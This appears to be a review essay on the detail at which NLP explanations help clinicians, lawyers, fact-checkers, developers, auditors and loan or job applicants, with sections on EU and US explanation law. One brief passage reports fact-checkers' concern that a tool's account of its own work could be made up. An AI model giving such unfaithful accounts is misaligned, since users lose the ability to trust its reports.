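Generative models can quote their evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested 14 models on 222 invented clinical questions answerable from four sets of medical guidelines. The models had to support their answers with exact quotes. An automated procedure then checked whether each factual claim had a citation, whether the quoted words appeared in the guideline, and whether they fully supported the claim without any other context. The last check is strict, since a clinician might accept a quote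 that leaves out something every clinician knows. A language model did the judging, so the results are about what a careful reader could verify and don't show what a clinician would do with the quotes during a busy shift. The paper notes that professionals may not have time to check sources.

The best evidence on clinicians is about agreement. Neither Mullenbach and colleagues nor the study with three physicians tested whether highlights helped anyone code records better, or compared people using word-level explanations with people using sentence-level ones.

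### Lawyers and the reasons for a ruling

Several research groups have trained models to predict a court's ruling from a description of the case. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights and presents whole paragraphs as the model's reasons. Paragraphs suit these cases because the court numbers them and lawyers cite them by number. A paragraph also shows a lawyer the circumstances of a fact, which a list of highlighted words would leave out.

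A paragraph can contain reasons on both sides of a case. Consider an invented sentence from a rent dispute: "The tenant paid three months late, after the landlord had agreed in writing to wait." The first clause supports a ruling against the tenant, and the second opposes it. A single score for the sentence or its paragraph combines the two. Highlighting "late" and "agreed" separately doesn't show that the agreement excuses the delay. The clause is probably the most useful unit for a lawyer here.

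For *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024), a lawyer and two law students marked the text that supported each judgment and the text that opposed it over five months. Earlier projects, including the one on the European court, had collected only the reasons for the outcome. After a pilot round, the three discussed their disagreements and settled on a common version. This makes the markings more consistent, but harder to use for measuring how much lawyers differ when they aren't asked to agree.

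The annotators also read the whole of each case, while the models received only the facts. The project gave annotators the whole case so that those who already knew it wouldn't have an advantage over those who didn't. But someone who has read the court's reasoning may mark a fact because the court relied on it. A model that relies on a different fact could still have a legally sound reason, so low agreement with these markings doesn't prove that the model reasons badly. Even if agreement were high, lawyers might not predict better with the model's help.

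Other projects ask lawyers to rate written explanations. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) had legal experts score machine-written explanations for 50 Indian cases. In *Vichara* (2026), three practising advocates, each with seven or eight years of experience, rated 25 explanations from each of four language models. They saw the case document and the predicted outcome, and judged the explanations on clarity, usefulness and a quality called linking. *Vichara* used ratings because its structured explanations differ in form and granularity from the reference explanations in existing datasets, so comparing the two directly wouldn't have been informative.

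These ratings are closer to liking than to agreement, although a lawyer's opinion of whether an explanation is useful in practice has some value. A lawyer can rate an explanation as clear even when the prediction it explains is wrong. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would have to show lawyers the facts without the ruling, have them predict the outcome with different kinds of help, and include cases that the model gets wrong. None of these four projects did that, and none had the same lawyers use both word-level and paragraph-level reasons for the same case.

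### Fact-checkers and journalists

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten professional fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. What they wanted from an automated tool depended on the stage of the work:

| Stage | What they wanted explained |
| --- | --- |
| Finding claims to check | Very little, since a bad suggestion costs little |
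| Finding evidence | Why a document is relevant, and which part of it matters |
| Reaching a verdict | The specific evidence used, the steps taken and the reasons for any uncertainty |
| Publishing | Enough for readers to repeat the check themselves |

The same person may therefore want no explanation at one time and a precise one at another. When fact-checkers did want an explanation, they mostly asked for specific parts that they could check. One wanted tools for detecting manipulated videos to show the exact moments where something looks wrong, so that she could examine them and show them to her readers. Another said she would click on every source a tool gave her to make sure it supported the tool's output.

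They were much less interested in technical detail. One tool came with a 20-page academic paper on its methods, which a journalist with some technical knowledge said she couldn't understand. Confidence scores weren't much more useful. One interviewee asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean, and another said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. He wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for instance that a report's author had often had papers retracted.

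They disagreed about how faithful an explanation had to be. Some would accept one that didn't reflect how the tool really worked, as long as it gave readers clues they could follow. Others worried that the tool's account of what it had done might be made up. An unfaithful explanation may do limited harm when a fact-checker always opens the source, because the verdict rests on the source. It would matter more to someone deciding whether to use the tool at all.

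These are stated needs, and people don't always use what they ask for. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, measured decisions by having 406 online workers and 27 journalists judge news articles with the help of a simulated AI. One version showed only the AI's rating of the article. Another highlighted claims worth checking and emotional language, and scored how hard the article was to read. The third gave a short written explanation.

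The written explanations improved the online workers' accuracy but made no difference to the journalists'. The explanations and highlights also made the system seem more useful, understandable and trustworthy, and could lead online workers to follow it blindly when it was wrong.

In *Beyond Transparency*, a later paper on what appears to be the same experiment, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) describe the journalists' results differently. They report that the median accuracy of both groups was higher with written explanations, and that the results varied more. The two accounts may be compatible, because a median can rise without the difference being statistically significant. If the 27 journalists were spread evenly over the three versions, there were only nine in each, and one or two people could move the median. The study therefore doesn't establish that explanations don't help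 experts.

The researchers made the highlights by hand and took the written explanations partly from a fact-checking website. The explanations could include facts that weren't in the article, so an online worker who did better with them may just have learned the answer. A journalist is more likely to have known it already. Like the quiz, this experiment can't separate the effect of an explanation's form from the effect of the amount of new information in it.

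### Do experts want detail and lay users summaries?

"Detail" can mean smaller units or more information, and the two often conflict. A highlighted word is the smallest unit but gives the least information. The fact-checkers wanted small units, such as one moment in a video, but also a full record of the search. The physicians couldn't agree on a unit. These findings give little support to the idea that a profession has one preferred level.

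The evidence on lay users is also mixed. The online workers in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment benefited from short written explanations, as the common view predicts. But in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a clear preference for the underlying documents among 208 online workers. Participants saw claims with an AI's verdict and a certainty score, and could open the two documents the AI had used. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. All participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

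Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. Those who got a written explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. Lay users, too, seem to turn from a summary to its source when the summary looks wrong.

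Easy access probably made a large difference. Participants could open the documents with a click, without leaving the page, and had nothing else to do. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the sources were ordinary links, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. People's judgments of a document's usefulness also don't measure how much it improved their decisions.

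The stronger argument for adapting the level to the reader is that expertise changes how much someone can get from a small unit. Imagine that a model has coded 100 patient records and made 20 mistakes. Checking the highlighted words takes ten seconds per record, and reading the paragraph around them takes a minute. An expert can spot half of the mistakes from the words and 90% from the paragraphs. A novice can spot 10% from the words and 50% from the paragraphs. (All these figures are invented.) On average, they would catch this many mistakes:

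| Reader and unit | In 20 minutes | In 100 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert, words | 10 | 10 |
| Expert, paragraphs | 3.6 | 18 |
| Novice, words | 2 | 2 |
| Novice, paragraphs | 2 | 10 |

With 20 minutes, the expert does best with words, because there is only time to read 20 paragraphs. With 100 minutes, the expert does best with paragraphs. The novice never does better with words. Short explanations therefore suit only experts with little time, which is roughly the opposite of giving experts longer explanations and novices shorter ones. The quiz results fit this pattern, since experts in a race benefited most from highlights and novices from passages, but they are too weak to confirm it.

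An expert's knowledge can also make a bad explanation look good. Suppose a record says "Treated for pneumonia in 2019, chest now clear", and a model gives the patient a code for current pneumonia and highlights "pneumonia". A physician who sees only that word has good reason to accept the code, because the word is what they would expect to find. They fill in the missing context and wrongly assume the pneumonia is current. A lay user might make the same mistake, but an expert may make it with more confidence. Showing the whole sentence would prevent the mistake, though it would take a few more seconds to read.

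The physician who judged CAML's snippets was partly protected against this because he saw five extra words on each side. He was still as ready to approve snippets from a method that ignored the model as he was to approve CAML's. This is acceptable for experts who want to know whether a diagnosis is right, since they are judging the evidence in the record. It is a problem when they want to know whether to trust the model with the next patient, because they may be crediting it with their own reasoning.

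Finer evidence doesn't help experts who lack the time to use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that compared the claims in an AI's answers about academic papers with the claims and evidence in the papers themselves. The researchers trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the AI's text in much the same way. They liked the idea of checking each claim, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated display made it difficult.

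## Developers, auditors and people subject to a decision

Physicians, lawyers and fact-checkers mostly judge one case at a time, while developers and auditors have to judge how a model behaves over thousands of texts. An unsuccessful applicant for a loan or a job cares about their own case, but usually can't see the model or the decisions made about other applicants.

Most explanations have gone to developers. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Organisations that used explanations in a working system mostly gave them to machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults in the model. Few explanations reached the people the model affected. The interviews took place before chatbots with citations became common, so the balance may have shifted.

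Explanations don't always help developers fix problems, either. For the master's thesis *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, Nelen (2024) built a tool that shows how uncertain a language model is, scores single tokens, and explains why the model produced one output rather than another. The tool suited the data scientists' way of working and helped them understand the model, but it didn't show them how to make the model more accurate or what to do about its errors.

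### From one suspicious word to a pattern

Developers may need explanations that cover more than a single text but less than the whole dataset. In *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023) explain a model's behaviour over groups of texts, such as reviews of the same kind of business or of similar length. They trained a small neural network to identify complaints, using 35,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants, hotels and beauty businesses. They scored words with a method that works backwards through the network's layers and divides the output among the words. In a test on 7,000 reviews, the network wrongly labelled 195 as complaints and missed 177 actual complaints.

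A developer could start with one of those errors. A satisfied customer wrote that they "did not feel like things were dirty", and the model gave a 90% probability that this was a complaint. Jalali and colleagues trace the mistake to the word "dirty", but this one error might just be an odd case.

A developer might next list the words that matter most across all the reviews. The list starts with "misleading", "tasteless", "miserable" and "worst", which look sensible, so the developer would see no sign of a problem. These words also explain very little of the model's behaviour, because each appears in only a few reviews. Jalali and colleagues estimate that a developer might have to check at least the top 100 words to cover a good share of the texts.

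Reading the errors group by group was more informative. Jalali and colleagues found that ignored negation was very common among the false alarms. For example, the model labelled as complaints a review praising a "non stuffy" restaurant and another telling people to "stop tossing hate remarks". In the word lists for two of the three kinds of business, "no" and "not" are among the 25 words that count most towards a complaint. Complaints do often contain "not", but together with the errors, the lists suggest that the model treats "not" as further evidence of a complaint instead of letting it reverse the words that follow. The network's design may be partly to blame, because its filters read at most two neighbouring words at a time, and "not" and "dirty" are several words apart.

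To confirm this, a developer could write pairs of reviews that differ only in a negation and count how often the model gets each one right. Jalali and colleagues didn't run this test. They read selected errors and don't report how many of the 195 false alarms involved negation, so the pattern is a good hypothesis that hasn't been measured.

Groups can also reveal faults that look harmless in a single text. When Jalali and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of business, names such as Tina, Natalie and Jennifer appeared in one group among the 100 words that counted most as evidence that a review was not a complaint. The paper labels this group hotels, but its "hotel" examples are reviews of nail salons and its "beauty" examples are reviews of hotels, so the labels appear to be swapped. Customers of a nail salon often name the person who served them, so one highlighted "Natalie"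 would seem unremarkable, but several women's names in one list suggest that the model has learned to treat them as praise. The equivalent list for a single model trained on all three kinds of business contained no such names, so a developer could try training on them together.

### What single cases can't tell an auditor

An auditor who reads 50 explanations and finds nothing wrong may still have missed a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no case of it (0.99⁵⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 cases. These figures assume that the company didn't choose the cases and that the auditor would recognise the fault in an explanation. The second assumption can fail, as it did when two different models produced identical highlights for "not bad".

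Reading more explanations doesn't help an auditor when they all concern the same outcome. If the explanations of several refused job applications highlight "career break", the auditor still can't tell from refusals alone how many applicants with career breaks the model accepted, or how it treated similar applicants without one.

Group-level evidence can. Imagine that a company uses a model to find complaints among its customers' messages, and an auditor groups the messages by how many of their words the model doesn't recognise. (The numbers are invented.)

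| Messages | Complaints | Complaints missed | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few unknown words | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Many unknown words | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 500 | 38 | 7.6% |

The overall figure doesn't show that the model barely works for one group. Jalali and colleagues suggest grouping texts this way, and give the made-up example of a Spanish review that a model gets wrong because the word for "disappointing" isn't in its vocabulary. A word-level explanation of that error would show no strong complaint words, so it would look much like the explanation of a contented customer's message. If many of the messages in the second row come from people writing in another language, the company is serving those people worse. The auditor would have to check whether they do, because typing errors and slang also produce unknown words.

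A badly chosen group can hide a problem too. Jalali and colleagues point out that "cheap" is usually criticism in a restaurant review but can be praise in a hotel review. If the word raises the probability of a complaint by 0.2 for restaurants and lowers it by 0.2 for hotels, its average effect over equal numbers of each is zero. A list of important words for the whole dataset would then leave out "cheap", even though it matters in both groups.

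The choice of measure also matters. To look for gender bias, Jalali and colleagues check whether the embedding of each important word is closer to male words such as "he" and "man" or to female words such as "she" and "woman". By this measure, "architect" is male and "nurse" is female. These associations describe how people use the words and don't show that the classifier treats men and women differently. An auditor could test for unequal treatment more directly by swapping the names and pronouns in the texts and comparing the outputs.

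Explanations of single cases become useful to an auditor after a comparison between groups has revealed a problem, because they can suggest its cause. The auditor therefore works from groups to single cases, roughly the reverse of the developer who started with "dirty".

### What the law requires

A person subject to a decision can't run any of these comparisons, so what they learn depends largely on what the law requires others to tell them.

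In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she *was* creditworthy.

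The Court ruled that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation therefore has to be faithful. It also has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

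The term "fully automated" is broader than it might seem. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. It applies to most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk. These include employment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and judging creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role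 and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. The act's original timetable, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces, set a general date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions that don't include Article 86. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out, moved the obligations for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. If someone relies on it before December 2027, a company could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover yet, because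 the rules for classifying them are in Section 1 of Chapter III and so are also delayed.

US credit law is older and more concrete. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, it isn't enough to report that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The duty to give specific reasons is in the act itself, so the regulator can't remove it by withdrawing guidance.

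None of these laws specifies whether a reason should be a word, a phrase or a sentence, but they do rule out some very brief or very detailed explanations, such as a bare score or a complete formula.

### "Why was I refused, and what could I change?"

These are two questions, and a list of scores answers the second one badly. Suppose a lender's model reads application letters, adds up a score for each part and approves any letter that totals zero or more. One applicant's letter totals −3. (This is an invented and very simple model.)

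| Part of the letter | Score | Possible change | Total after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I was declared bankrupt in 2021. | −6 | None | −3 |
| I start my new job in June. | −4 | Apply after starting, which makes this score 0 | +1 |
| I rent a room. | −1 | Rent a flat, which makes this score 0 | −2 |
| Everything else | +8 | None needed | −3 |

The bankruptcy comes first in a list of what counted against the applicant. It fairly explains why the lender refused, but the applicant can't change it. The second row gives the change that would reverse the decision. The applicant could also rent a flat, but that would cost money and leave the decision the same.

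Scores for single words make this harder still. If the −4 falls on "start" and "June", the applicant can't tell whether the problem is the month, the new job or the lack of a salary until then. They might reword the letter, and replacing "start" with "continue" could win approval, but only by misleading the lender.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have led to a different result, for example, "We would have approved your application if you had already started your new job." The Court of Justice said this kind of information could be enough. But a program that searches a text for the smallest edit that flips the output may well find a single word, such as "continue". The lender has to describe a change in the applicant's circumstances, which usually takes a clause or a sentence.

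### What a stated reason can hide

The counterfactual about the new job is accurate, but it omits the bankruptcy, which counted for more. Any short list of reasons leaves something out, and what it leaves out can depend on a choice the applicant never sees.

The commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be that of all applicants, or only of those who just passed. Here are some invented scores for one applicant:

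| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Income | 15 | 18 | 27 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 12 | 10 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in payment history (10 points) when compared with people who just passed, but in income (12 points) when compared with everyone. Both reasons are true of the same model, but an applicant who hears only about income may spend a year trying to earn more when paying bills on time would have been the easier way to pass.

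A reason that sounds neutral can also stand in for a characteristic such as age or immigration status. "Length of residence" is an example, because young people and recent immigrants have often lived at their address for less time. An applicant can't tell from one letter whether a lender refuses either group unusually often, since that requires an auditor to compare decisions across many applicants.

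### What job seekers, recruiters and employers wanted

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, asked people on different sides of the same decision what would help them. They interviewed two job seekers, two recruiters and two company representatives for about an hour each. Participants saw three explanations of a program's matches between candidates and vacancies: a diagram of the links between a person and a job, such as similar roles; a text that ChatGPT had written from the diagram; and a bar chart of the most important features.

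| Group | Preferred explanation | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job seekers | A short, clearly structured text | To judge a vacancy quickly |
| Recruiters | A text, with a longer version available | To have arguments for persuading both sides |
| Company representatives | A simplified diagram | To see complex connections at a glance |

All three groups disliked the bar chart, which was the closest of the three explanations to a list of word scores. At least part of the problem was what the bars described, since many stood for other vacancies and candidates that the participants had never heard of. One job seeker wanted the chart to show her own skills instead, for example that her experience with Excel had counted and her ability to drive a truck had not. A company representative thought the chart could help check that the model ignored irrelevant details, which is closer to auditing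 than to hiring.

The job seekers also wanted the salary, the travel distance and the minimum requirements at the top. These details help someone decide whether to apply, but the salary isn't a reason for the match if the program didn't use it. A display that mixes such details with the actual reasons could be useful but unfaithful to how the program made the match.

Each group had two people, so a single different participant could have changed any row of the table. The company representatives read a more abstract text than the job seekers did, so they may have been rejecting that text rather than texts in general. All the explanations were of recommendations, and someone trying to contest a refusal might want more than a short paragraph.

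### How specific people want reasons to be

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) reports two larger experiments in which online workers repeatedly chose between two explanations of the same decision. The first had 216 participants and covered advertisements and refused loans. The second had 960 and covered only loans, both approved and refused. Each explanation contained three or six features, either specific (basketballnews.com) or general (sports websites). The table uses some of the estimates to show how often an average participant would choose each option if the two explanations were otherwise alike.

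| Decision explained | Chooses specific over general | Chooses six features over three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing an advertisement | 41% | 66% |
| Refusing a loan (first experiment) | 66% | 72% |
| Approving a loan for a laptop | 73% | 68% |
| Approving a mortgage | 72% | 67% |

People wanted specific reasons for loans and general ones for advertisements. Ramon and colleagues suggest that people think more concretely once they have applied for something, though they can't rule out other explanations. For loans, participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking preferred specific reasons more strongly.

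The explanations also differed in format. Some were counterfactuals, and others ranked the features that had mattered. People clearly preferred rankings when the loan was approved. When it was refused, they had no significant preference, even though counterfactuals are most useful then.

Participants answered on behalf of a fictional customer, and nobody measured whether they understood the explanations or could act on them. "Specific" also referred to naming a website instead of a category, not to the length of a passage. The results suggest that people would prefer "missed two card payments in March" to "payment behaviour", but they don't show whether people would rather see a highlighted word or a highlighted sentence.

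Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, had 280 people rate explanations of a model that judges credit risk. Participants rated explanations with one feature as detailed enough only about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. They also rated one-feature explanations the least understandable. The exact understandability figures are doubtful because the paper reports more than 80% agreement for explanations with two or three features but only about 75% for the best combination of format and number of features.

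Both studies are evidence against giving a single word as the reason for a refusal. Neither tested giving four reasons, the most that would be helpful according to the commentary on Regulation B.

### Knowledge and goals instead of job titles

In the interviews about job recommendations, people's roles only loosely predicted what they wanted. The two recruiters disagreed about how long the text should be. One job seeker who knew a lot about AI still preferred the text, while the company representatives, who had no strong background in AI, preferred the diagram. Schellingerhout and colleagues think experience with charts mattered more than knowledge of AI.

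*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues for describing people by what they know. It distinguishes formal knowledge, which comes from study, from instrumental knowledge, which comes from using something, and personal knowledge, which comes from lived experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data or the wider setting. A loan applicant may have no formal knowledge of credit scoring but knows why they left their last job. If an explanation shows the sentence about that job, the applicant can say that the model misread it, but they may not notice the error if only the word "left" is highlighted.

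Suresh and colleagues also separate people's broad goals from the smaller tasks that serve them. A developer wants to improve a model, and an applicant wants to overturn a refusal. But if the model has ignored the "never" in "I have never missed a payment", both need to find that out, and both could see it from the same clause. Two auditors may have less in common if one checks for discrimination and the other checks whether refusal letters give the required reasons.

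Roles still matter for deciding who is owed an explanation. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation and the organisation using the system a duty to provide it, regardless of what either knows. A lender also can't test each applicant's knowledge before writing a letter. The framework is hard to turn into experiments too, because three kinds of knowledge in three contexts make nine things a person may or may not have. That gives 512 possible profiles, even before considering the person's goals.
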